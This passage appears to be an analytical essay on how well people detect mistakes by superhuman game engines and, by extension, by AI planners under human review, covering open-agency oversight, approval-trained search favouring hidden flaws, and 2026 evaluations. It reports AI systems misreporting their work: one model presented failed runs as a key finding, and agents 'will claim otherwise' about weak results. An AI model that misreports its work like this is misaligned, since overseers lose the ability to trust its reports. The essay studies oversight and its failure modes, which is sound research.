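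An engine's records can sometimes show whether a strange move was a mistake. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who once reported what he thought was a mistake in a game KataGo had played against itself. Morse thought KataGo had overlooked a clever tactic that appeared about 50 moves later and decided the game by two points. The person who had run the game checked the records and found that KataGo had anticipated the tactic. It had chosen that line as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

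### Mistakes that looked like insight

People probably overrated one of Deep Blue's moves in its 1997 match against Kasparov. Deep Blue was losing the first game when, on move 44, it moved a rook for no apparent reason. It resigned one move later. Murray Campbell, one of the program's designers, told Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that, because of a bug, the program had failed to select a move and had fallen back on a random one.

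Kasparov and his assistants didn't know this when they analysed the game. They found that the more natural rook move would have led to checkmate some twenty moves later, and concluded that Deep Blue had looked that far ahead and chosen something else. They may well have been right about the natural move, but they wrongly assumed that Deep Blue had done the same analysis. It is easy to explain any strange move in a lost position this way, because the alternatives lose too and a strong analyst can show how.

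In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and tightened its control of the position instead. This looked so human that Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. He later resigned, but by the next day analysts had found a defence that seemed to draw by repeated checks. If they were right, Deep Blue had given up a winning position shortly before the end, and Kasparov had missed the draw. He explained afterwards that he hadn't expected a machine that had played so well to overlook something so simple. Kramnik's resignation against Deep Fritz in 2002, also in a position that was probably drawn, suggests that other top players can make the same mistake.

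Silver connects the two games by arguing that the random move made Kasparov overestimate Deep Blue. That is plausible but hard to check, since Deep Blue's good play in the second game would have impressed Kasparov anyway.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Strong players can learn to find some moves they would normally reject. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and taught them to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles.

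The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They collected positions in which one version of AlphaZero and a slightly stronger version preferred different moves. They searched for patterns in the network's activations that were stronger along the line AlphaZero chose than along inferior lines in its search tree. To check that each pattern was useful, they tried to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions. They also required the pattern to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

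Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas. They first tried about four puzzles for each idea, then saw AlphaZero's moves and expected continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers never named or described the ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
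| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first-round puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn could chase it away by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the turn White seems to waste. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. Even a world-class player missed the point of the bishop move, so a spectator could understandably call it aimless.

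The gains are evidence of learning, but the study was small. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. A simple calculation from their counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the result less certain but still unlikely to be pure chance. The study also had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have done better partly because they had learned to expect strange answers. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it than others.

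*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, so finding the move was only part of the difficulty.

The more important limitation for detecting errors is that AlphaZero's move was always the right answer. A grandmaster who only became better at predicting AlphaZero would score higher, but would also be more inclined to approve its mistakes. To measure whether players can tell strange sound moves from strange errors, researchers would have to mix the two, confirm which were which with a solver or a much deeper search, and count the false alarms and misses.

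### Correcting an engine's advice

Correspondence chess is a closer test of whether people can improve on an engine. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Everyone can get strong recommendations, so a player who wins regularly must have some other advantage, such as better hardware, more patience or better judgement about when to distrust the engine.

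People used to add a good deal to engines' play. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who were also using engines. Kasparov later credited the amateurs' win to their skill at directing the machines. They examined positions with several programs and pushed the analysis further where it looked doubtful.

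This advantage has become much harder to demonstrate. The great majority of games in recent correspondence world championship finals have ended in draws. Engines may now make so few mistakes at these time limits that people have almost nothing to correct. Or people may still find better moves, but the opponent's engine can hold the draw anyway. The results alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a correction that improves a drawn position without winning it doesn't change the score.

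In either case, correspondence players, unlike a spectator judging a move on sight, can play out the engine's recommendation, try an alternative, and see whether the evaluation changes. Morse describes learning Go from KataGo in a similar way. He predicts that a different move would gain half a point, then checks. When KataGo instead shows a loss of three points, he tries to work out why. He says weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right if KataGo's analysis supports it.

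### OpenAI Five's public games

A human opponent can benefit from an engine's error without identifying it, by trying different approaches until one works. Some teams did this in April 2019 against OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map in real time. OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions, OG, by two games to none, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days.

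In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the program, which won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, and one team reportedly won ten in a row. That team had presumably found a method that worked repeatedly, because even a team with a one-in-ten chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in ten billion attempts.

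The program wasn't learning during these games, so a method that worked once could keep working. It also played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's more than a hundred characters. A few thousand teams had a few days to experiment, and fewer than 1% of them ever won, but their wins show that beating the program didn't require a specially trained adversary. Nobody would have seen these losses if OpenAI had arranged only the match against OG.

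### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

The match conditions and the games suggest that Shin's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 was not another case of a person finding an engine's weaknesses.

Shin chose the two-stone handicap. White received only half a point of komi, so Shin started each game about 18 points ahead. He also had far more time, five hours against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, and the organisers seem to have left KataGo's handicap mode off. Morse told Lantz that next year they may turn this mode on and let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns.

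Even so, Shin did better than expected from earlier results. Morse estimates that the Chinese engine Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute a move. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, and a player with a 20% chance would do so about 10% of the time. Shin's five hours probably improved his chances a good deal.

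In the first game, KataGo's first stone (move 3, after the two handicap stones) was an unusually distant approach to one of Shin's corners. Morse took it as a sign that the handicap mode was on. He says such a move should be extremely rare with the mode off, and he has no explanation for it. By Morse's account, Shin took the move to mean that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him rather than the best ones. He therefore played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

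Nobody has shown that move 3 was a mistake, but it resembles Deep Blue's random rook move. In both cases, a strong player saw a strange move, assumed the engine had a reason for it, and changed his plans. Shin's interpretation of move 3 may have done more damage than the move's effect on the board.

In the second game, Shin used the flying dagger opening to fill up a corner early. He had studied its complications beforehand, largely with KataGo's own analysis, and KataGo's search could not take this preparation into account. According to 羊城晚报, Shin later thought at one point that he was losing, but calmed down and found the right move. He won by 4.5 points. Some of KataGo's moves in the game differed from those people got when they ran it at home with more time, which made them suspicious. Morse was reluctant to call the moves it played in the game mistakes, because KataGo had been losing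 the whole time, but thought they may have made a comeback slightly less likely.

In the third game, Shin avoided big fights, attacked at move 80 to build a framework that he turned into territory, and won by 11.5 points, 观察者网 reports. He therefore gave up about seven points of his initial lead. Morse thinks that Shin gave up most of them on purpose, to keep the position simple, and that he made no move anybody would call wrong. Shin told Busan Ilbo that he was sure before move 100 that he would win (*신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, 2026).

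He also said that he didn't think he had beaten AI, and that games without a handicap were still too hard. This seems fair, since his wins mostly show that the best human can protect a large lead against KataGo under these conditions. They don't show that he could recognise its errors, and he didn't use the attack on loops.

But Shin sometimes disagrees with KataGo. In January 2019, when he was 18 and had just lost to the Korean Go engine HanDol, he told Aju News that artificial intelligence "basically makes no mistakes". Morse says that in more recent commentaries on his own championship games, Shin has occasionally called a KataGo recommendation an error and given the move he considers correct. Nobody can say how often he is right without checking those positions more deeply.

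### When strangeness is useful evidence

The chance that a strange move is an error varies widely with the situation. The table changes one assumption at a time from the earlier example, again with illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Moves that are serious errors | Sound moves that look bizarre | Chance that a bizarre move is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 1 in 200 | 2% | 11% |
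| The result is already settled | 1 in 200 | 20% | 1% |
| The observer knows the engine's style well | 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 33% |
| The engine handles this kind of position badly | 1 in 10 | 2% | 74% |

In the second row, the engine makes so many harmless slack moves that a spectator can infer almost nothing from a move's strangeness. The third row describes the effect that experience with engines can have. Professionals have now seen ten years of moves like move 37, so fewer sound moves surprise them. In the last row, a spectator should take a strange move seriously as a possible mistake because the engine is in a fortress, a large loop or another position that it often misjudges. Knowing the engine's record in such positions helps more than a better eye for strange moves.

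A specific refutation is much stronger evidence of an error than strangeness is. Suppose a strong player can find a refutation for 30% of serious errors, and wrongly believes they have found one for only 1 in 2,000 sound moves. Even if only 1 in 200 of the engine's moves is a serious error, a move that the player claims to refute is then an error about 75% of the time. When Kim Myungwan found the right reply to Lee's wedge during the broadcast, he had a line of play that other people could check.

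Morse thinks that Shin read out sequences better than KataGo did in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several resulting positions was better. This is one teacher's opinion of an engine limited to 20 seconds a move. If he is right, people should be best at catching errors that lead to a concrete loss, such as an avoidable capture, and worst at catching small misjudgments that never lead to one. Morse says that people mostly lose to engines a fraction of a point at a time, and that KataGo loses to itself in the same way. He also points out that the loop weakness became famous because it was easy for people to understand, and that there is no reason why KataGo's other weaknesses should be easy to understand.

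### When deference hides an error

羊城晚报 observed that players assume an engine has an answer ready when it neglects an unsettled group. This habit is sensible. Suppose attacking such a group loses 3 points if the engine has an answer and gains 60 if it doesn't. The attack is worthwhile only if the engine has no answer more than 3/63 of the time, or about 5%. If the engine has an answer 98% of the time, attacking every neglected group loses an average of 1.7 points per attack, so the player does better to leave them all alone.

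A player who follows this policy will also never punish the other two groups out of a hundred. They won't learn that the engine made a mistake, because the group survives and looks as if it had always been safe. An engine can therefore keep a reputation for always having an answer without anybody testing it. 羊城晚报 also reports that strong players respond by avoiding fights altogether, which makes such tests even rarer.

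Deferring to an engine is most dangerous when its reputation comes from ordinary positions and the current one is unusual. KataGo usually judges correctly when it can neglect a group, but that is weak evidence that it can safely neglect a large loop. Its estimated chance of winning is also unreliable here, because the misjudgment that leads it to neglect the loop also inflates the estimate. The opponent has to count the loop's liberties and read out the capture.

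## Arguments for and against expecting the same errors from AI planners

A player who wrongly defers to KataGo loses a game. Wrongly deferring to a planner, an AI system that proposes real-world actions for people or other programs to judge, could do far more harm. Suppose a planner is very capable and isn't trying to deceive anyone, but sometimes makes serious mistakes. The practical question is how many of those mistakes reviewers would catch before approving a plan.

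### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to organise this kind of review. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), divides the work among separate AI systems:

1. People state a goal, and generative models, such as large language models, draft many different plans for reaching it.
2. Other systems criticise and compare the drafts, which helps people choose one and discard the rest.
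3. Specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

The planner has to write its plans down because other systems carry them out. Drexler says that people may be able to read the plans too, "with caveats", and suggests rejecting any that come with poor explanations. Commenters on the proposal disagree about how much people would do. One worries that human decisions would make the process too slow. Another replies that AI systems would do most of the checking, since nobody could read terabytes of machine instructions.

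Drexler leaves board games to single agents, because one player has to make quick decisions. Still, a Go engine has comparable parts, with a policy output that proposes moves and a value output that criticises them. In KataGo both come from one network trained on the same games, so they can share a blind spot. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent. If three critics each miss 10% of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if 5% of errors fall in a blind spot they share, at least one in 20 does.

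Training the critics separately may not be enough, since independently trained Go engines shared the blind spot for loops. A critic that works differently is more promising. For example, an alpha-beta search can quickly find a checkmate that Leela has missed.

### The optimistic argument

The case for expecting reviewers to do well goes like this:

1. A planner that isn't deceptive has no reason to disguise its mistakes.
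2. Its mistakes will therefore resemble those of game engines, which don't disguise theirs either.
3. Engine mistakes often look absurd, even to ordinary players.
4. Reviewers will therefore catch many of the planner's mistakes.

Mistakes are usually easier to find when the planner isn't trying to hide them. A deceptive planner would put flaws where reviewers were least likely to look, while a fallible but honest one makes mistakes where its own knowledge is weak, which may be in subjects people know well. Reviewers can also use the honest planner's records, much as Morse used KataGo's logs to see what the engine had predicted. But mistakes can be hard to see even when nobody hides them, as KataGo's half-point endgame errors were.

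The claim that engine errors look absurd is based on famous errors, which are a biased sample. The most damaging errors are also not always the easiest to see. Abandoning a huge loop of stones is both disastrous and obvious, but nearly everyone missed AlphaGo's mistake at move 79.

Even if reviewers catch many mistakes, that may not be enough. Suppose 2% of plans contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those. One plan in 250 still goes ahead with a serious error, so an organisation that reviews 100 plans has about a 33% chance of approving at least one such plan. If reviewers catch 95%, the chance falls to about 10%, which might be acceptable for delivery schedules but not for a chemical plant.

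### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued nearly the opposite in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), which he posted while AlphaGo was winning the third game of its match against Lee. Professionals had taken some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes, yet it kept winning. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo didn't play perfectly, but claimed that even professionals couldn't tell where its play was imperfect. If a professional prefers move X and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, the right conclusion is that X is worse than it looked or Y is better.

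He compared this to the stock market, where share prices are often wrong in hindsight, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether they are too high or too low. The comparison is imperfect because markets are hard to beat only when many people look for mispriced shares and correct the prices by trading. Nobody was trying to profit from KataGo's weakness with loops, so it survived for years.

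Yudkowsky also thought people might fail to recognise a good solution even when they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might see the point of evaporating water, but would dismiss a diagram of an air conditioner because they wouldn't know how pressure and heat are related. None of this requires deception, and Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo probably had no model of human players and wasn't deliberately hiding its strength.

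If he was right, reviewers who reject whatever looks wrong will mostly reject good plans. A panel of professionals might well have vetoed AlphaGo's move 37. But reviewers can sometimes test a plan they can't follow. People in the 11th century who didn't understand the diagram of the air conditioner could still feel the cold air if somebody built it.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and partly invalidated the essay. He used the term "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes beat, and wrote that this window "may be generally wider than I thought". The essay had treated the window as very narrow, joking that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for one week in late January.

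He revised his description of AlphaGo to "superhuman with bugs". Most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. A reviewer therefore can't rely on their impression of a move, but can't ignore it either.

The window has been very long in Go, where people were still beating superhuman engines years later by attacking loops of stones. This counts against Yudkowsky's original claim, because the errors are obvious to a competent player. It also partly supports him, because people learned how to cause those errors only from a specially trained program.

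Yudkowsky still maintained that chess engines had years earlier passed the point where anyone could see flaws in their play unaided. That is a good rule for ordinary positions, but Stockfish's trouble with fortresses shows that it doesn't hold for all positions. Whether a reviewer can see an engine's mistakes depends on the kind of position as well as the engine's strength.

### Misleading plans without intent

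A planner that compares many options using imperfect scores and chooses the highest can produce plans that look better than they are, without aiming to mislead anyone. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and the horizon effect is one example.

Suppose each option's score is its true quality plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the option with the highest score probably got there partly through a lucky error, and that error is larger on average when there are more options. The table assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

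| Options compared | Winner's average overestimate if all options are equally good | Winner's average overestimate if true quality varies as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

In the middle column, the search gains nothing, because the winner is no better than the rest. In the last column, the winner really is better than the average option, by the same amount as its overestimate. Half of its apparent lead is real and half is error. More generally, if true quality has a standard deviation of q and the errors have one of e, the share of the lead that is error is

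e² / (q² + e²)

Error accounts for only 10% of the top-rated option's lead when a planner's errors are a third as large as the real differences between options, but 90% when they are three times as large as those differences. A planner is therefore most misleading when it chooses between options that are hard to tell apart, or when it works in a field where it evaluates badly.

Reviewers who know these figures can discount the winner's score. Averaging also reduces the error. If an engine averages 100 independent evaluations of positions that follow each move, a typical error of 1 shrinks to 0.1. Neither remedy works against a blind spot like KataGo's with loops of stones, because the errors are all in the same direction.

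### When the score is human approval

Developers can't always score plans by their results, which may take years to arrive, so they may score them by whether people approve. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a LessWrong post written as a dialogue, shows how this can happen. One speaker imagines asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer, inspecting its proposals and discarding harmful ones. The other replies that the inspector would have to read an enormous number of plans, because good ones are such a tiny fraction of all possible plans.

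One commenter calculated that if one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to evaluate, finding a good one would take roughly 100,000 years. Another pointed out that the usual solution is to train a neural network to predict people's judgments and then search for plans the network rates highly.

A search like this can overrate a plan in two ways. The network may wrongly predict that the reviewers will approve the plan, in which case they will reject it when they see it. Or the network may predict their approval correctly, but the reviewers are wrong to approve the plan. Human review doesn't catch the second kind of error, and the search now selects for plans that reviewers wrongly approve.

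Suppose one in 100 of a planner's drafts leaves out an expensive safeguard. Reviewers rate these drafts highest because they look cheaper and the need for the safeguard isn't obvious. The planner submits the draft it predicts reviewers will rate highest.

| Drafts compared | Chance that the submitted plan lacks the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

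If a missing safeguard were obvious, reviewers would mark down the drafts that omitted it, and the planner would almost never submit one. The search therefore removes visible errors and favors hidden ones that make a plan more attractive. Reviewers would find fewer and fewer problems and might conclude that the planner was improving. This can happen without the planner detecting that the safeguard matters or that reviewers have overlooked its absence.

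Game engines don't have this problem, because their developers train them on game results. AlphaGo's bad moves looked bad to spectators partly because nobody had trained it to play moves that spectators liked. The optimistic argument therefore applies much better to planners trained on results than to planners trained on approval. Critics whose judgments weren't used in training would help, provided they didn't share the reviewers' blind spots.

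### How plans differ from games

Go has fixed rules, so an engine can compute exactly what position each move leads to and can only be wrong about how good that position is. A planner also has to predict how suppliers, patients or machines will respond, so it can be wrong in more ways. But reviewers may have information that the planner lacks, such as news that a supplier has just gone bankrupt. Go spectators never have this advantage, because the engine has the whole board as input. Yudkowsky expected the same difference to make superhuman solutions even harder to follow in the real world, where people don't know all the rules. Both effects seem likely, with local knowledge helping most on familiar parts of a plan and least on new technology.

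The lack of a clear final result makes errors harder for both planners and reviewers to detect. A lost game shows that something went wrong, even if nobody knows which move caused the loss, but a project can fail because of bad luck or succeed despite a bad plan. If a planner's habit lowers its projects' success rate from 60% to 50%, detecting the difference reliably would require nearly 400 projects with the habit and nearly 400 without it. Engine developers can play that many test games quickly.

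Game engines can also play themselves far more times than any planner could practise building factories. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, points out that AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of self-play. Self-play removes common errors much better than rare ones, which is why KataGo's remaining weaknesses are so strange. A planner that can't practise this way will probably keep more ordinary errors, such as unrealistic schedules. These errors make it less reliable, but they are also the ones experienced reviewers are best at catching. Planners come closest to self-play in software and mathematics, where they can easily run tests or check proofs.

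KataGo's worst defeats came from an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Most plans have no such opponent. Storms, for example, aren't chosen to exploit what an engineer forgot, so a planner could have a blind spot as bad as KataGo's and seldom run into it. This is a reason to expect fewer disasters, except when competitors, thieves or hostile governments want to defeat the plan. But the planner's own search can also lead it into a blind spot if it scores the plans there too highly. And without an opponent to exploit the errors, people may take much longer to discover them. Organisations could compensate by training a separate system to attack plans before approving them, much as Wang and colleagues trained one to attack KataGo.

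Real-world plans can be easier or harder to reverse than a game of Go. A Go player can't take back a move but can start another game. People can often try a plan in one town or factory and stop if it goes badly, as Drexler's small steps are meant to allow. But a trial misses problems that appear later or only at full scale. If a fault takes two years to show, a six-month trial will look like a success. Some actions allow no second attempt. MIRI's list includes the first really dangerous use of a very powerful AI system among these, because failure would be fatal. Reviewers would then have to find the error beforehand, and the record of Go engines gives little reason to expect that they would.

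The clearest advantage of plans over moves is that plans can come with explanations. An engine gives a move, an evaluation and an expected continuation. A planner can also list its assumptions, give reasons for each step and predict what should happen along the way. A reviewer can check each of these, and one false assumption may be enough to refute the plan. If AlphaGo had explained its response to the wedge, Kim Myungwan might have been able to say exactly what was wrong with the explanation.

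How much a planner's explanation helps depends on where it comes from. The reasons a planner gives may not be the ones that determined its choice, and if developers train it on approval, the search will favour persuasive explanations along with attractive plans. Rejecting badly explained plans, as Drexler suggests, would also throw out some good ones. Predictions are safer than arguments because reviewers can check them against what happens. If a planner predicts that a trial will cut costs by 10% in three months, reviewers can measure the result, however well or badly the planner writes.

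### Chess as harmless search

The dialogue about curing cancer is mainly about dangerous plans rather than mistaken ones. It argues that most plans powerful enough to work would involve gaining resources and power in ways that harm people, even if the AI system only writes the plans down. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, AI researcher Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list starts with beating a grandmaster at chess, then moves to writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and, finally, taking over the galaxy.

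Ngo observed that the argument has the same structure for every task, yet clearly fails for chess, since chess engines search powerfully and do no harm. He thought it probably failed for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis too, but was willing to concede that it worked for the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks. People are poorly suited to abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them at chess so easily. A system with little ability to pursue goals of its own might therefore beat them at medical research too.

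Several commenters replied that chess is safe because the program can only choose chess moves and its programmers can state the goal exactly. A system that knew about the outside world might find other ways to win. One commenter imagined it advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, which would reveal that the player knew about an affair. Ngo agreed that a system with wider powers would win more reliably, but argued that people don't need such a system to win at chess and may not need one for some harder tasks.

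The reply about chess moves applies to honest mistakes as well. The worst mistake a chess engine can make is a bad legal move, whereas a planner's worst mistake could be anything the people or machines carrying out the plan can do. Limiting those actions makes errors less harmful. It also makes review easier, because reviewers can check that a step is on a list of permitted actions without judging whether it is wise.

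Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different problem in the same comments. Even in chess, nobody can write out a full plan before the game. If the opponent has just three sensible replies on each of 40 moves, the plan has to cover about 10¹⁹ games. A system asked for a plan can therefore only give one move at a time, whose purpose may be unclear, or recommend that another reasoning system choose the moves during the game.

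Other commenters wondered whether a short book of instructions could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, by forcing his replies. One of them searched records of Carlsen's games and others for a suitable opening. Even with a promising line, a game had only about a 20% chance of following it for six moves, and the idea's main supporter gave it up. Soares accepted that some chess plans could be shortened without handing the decisions to another reasoner.

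Real plans have the same gap. Drug developers can't specify in advance what they will do after every possible test result, so reviewers who approve their plan are partly approving whoever will make the later decisions. The reviewers can ask to approve each step as it comes, but then they have to judge a single step without knowing what will follow, as the people watching AlphaGo's move 79 did.

Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, now looks right. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis, working with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with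 several proof-checking programs.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). People can rely on the proof without understanding it because a program can check every step, but no such program exists for a plan to build a factory or develop a drug.

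## What errors capable AI systems make in 2026

The planner in these arguments is hypothetical, but general AI systems already draft research reports and write mathematical proofs, and researchers have measured some of their mistakes. Most of these systems are large language models that can also read images and use software. Some of their errors are obvious, but others have got past several rounds of review.

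### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score requires a model to be right consistently across the variants and repeated tries. The five models averaged 86% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Repetition alone explains much of the drop, because a model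 with an independent 97% chance of being right each time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

An engine's average strength likewise doesn't show how badly it plays in its worst positions. But KataGo failed almost every time somebody built the right kind of loop, whereas the five best models gave at least one correct answer in every group of questions, so they were making mistakes on tasks they could do.

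The exam can't show how often models make silly mistakes in everyday use, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in a way that looked absurd. The exam is therefore a collection of visible errors, like the famous engine blunders, except that those were collected by accident. Testing the newest models on it also resembles testing a retrained KataGo against an old adversary, since nobody wrote the questions to defeat those models in particular.

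*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes something closer to KataGo's blind spot, in that models failed almost completely at a task people find easy. It tested six models on 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of them, while three people averaged 96%. One kind of puzzle involved counting tangled loops, and the people solved all of these while the models solved none. The resemblance to Go may be a coincidence, and newer models may do better.

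Anyone who looks at the picture can catch such a mistake. But people often ask a model to count things so that they don't have to look, and then they miss even visible errors.

### Work that looks finished

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, thinks the best models have largely stopped making this kind of mistake. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that this claim is slightly overstated for images, though it fits office work better.

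Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, grading the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. They had already removed one chart-making task because a model could usually do it acceptably, so the scores leave out some work that AI does well.

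The next round included newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Strong benchmark results were therefore a poor guide to how well a model did this work.

Some faults were easy to see, such as when Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra made a less obvious mistake while running a small experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Readers of the write-up could easily have believed this unless they opened the records of the failed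 runs, where they would have had a good chance of finding the cause.

In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, struggled to pick out the most important results and relied on their first attempts. Relying on a first attempt is a bit like playing from KataGo's policy output without search. Engines improve a great deal when they compare alternatives. Models might also benefit from drafting several versions and choosing the best, but only if there is a reliable way to tell which is best, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

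A model's preference for its own reports resembles a value network's confidence in a lost position, such as KataGo's when it had loops of stones that were doomed. A model that overrates its report is less likely to notice that it needs rewriting. The comparison is loose because a capture eventually proves KataGo wrong, whereas the quality of a report is partly a matter of judgement. People overrate their own work too, but this preference is still a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own work.

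The models also fell well short on a task with a measurable result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". People could check such a claim here by measuring the gains, rather than judging how convincing the agent's report was.

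### How often AI-written proofs are wrong

Researchers use exact solutions to find engine errors. Mathematics comes closer to providing such a standard than office work does, because a proof is either valid or invalid, but somebody usually has to read the whole argument to find out which.

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), about 30 experts refereed 39 solutions by four systems to ten problems, without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed at most minor revisions. The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little detail on the hardest ones. A system might justify a crucial claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or by citing a paper that didn't contain the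 result.

This pattern makes errors hard for reviewers to catch. If one step of a 50-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks ten steps at random has an 80% chance of missing it, and the steps they check will make them trust the rest. The system is most likely to go wrong where the mathematics is hardest, which is also where a reader has the most trouble. An experienced referee can check the hard steps first, just as a Go player who knows about loops can start by counting the loops' liberties.

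*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs from the same project. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs, and 13 of the proofs were flawed. That proportion can't serve as a general error rate, because the project chose problems that no leading model could solve at the time, and the paper discarded one system for making too many mistakes.

On much easier material, errors are rarer and simpler to repair. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) examines proofs of propositions from Euclid that Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote in three runs. An AI judge marked 29 proofs as wrong, and experts confirmed 26 of these. The judge had compared the other three with the longer proofs in a standard edition and objected to a missing case that the propositions, as stated, didn't require. Like the commentator who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, it had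 treated a departure from human practice as an error. When Claude tried the 26 faulty proofs again, it got all of them right.

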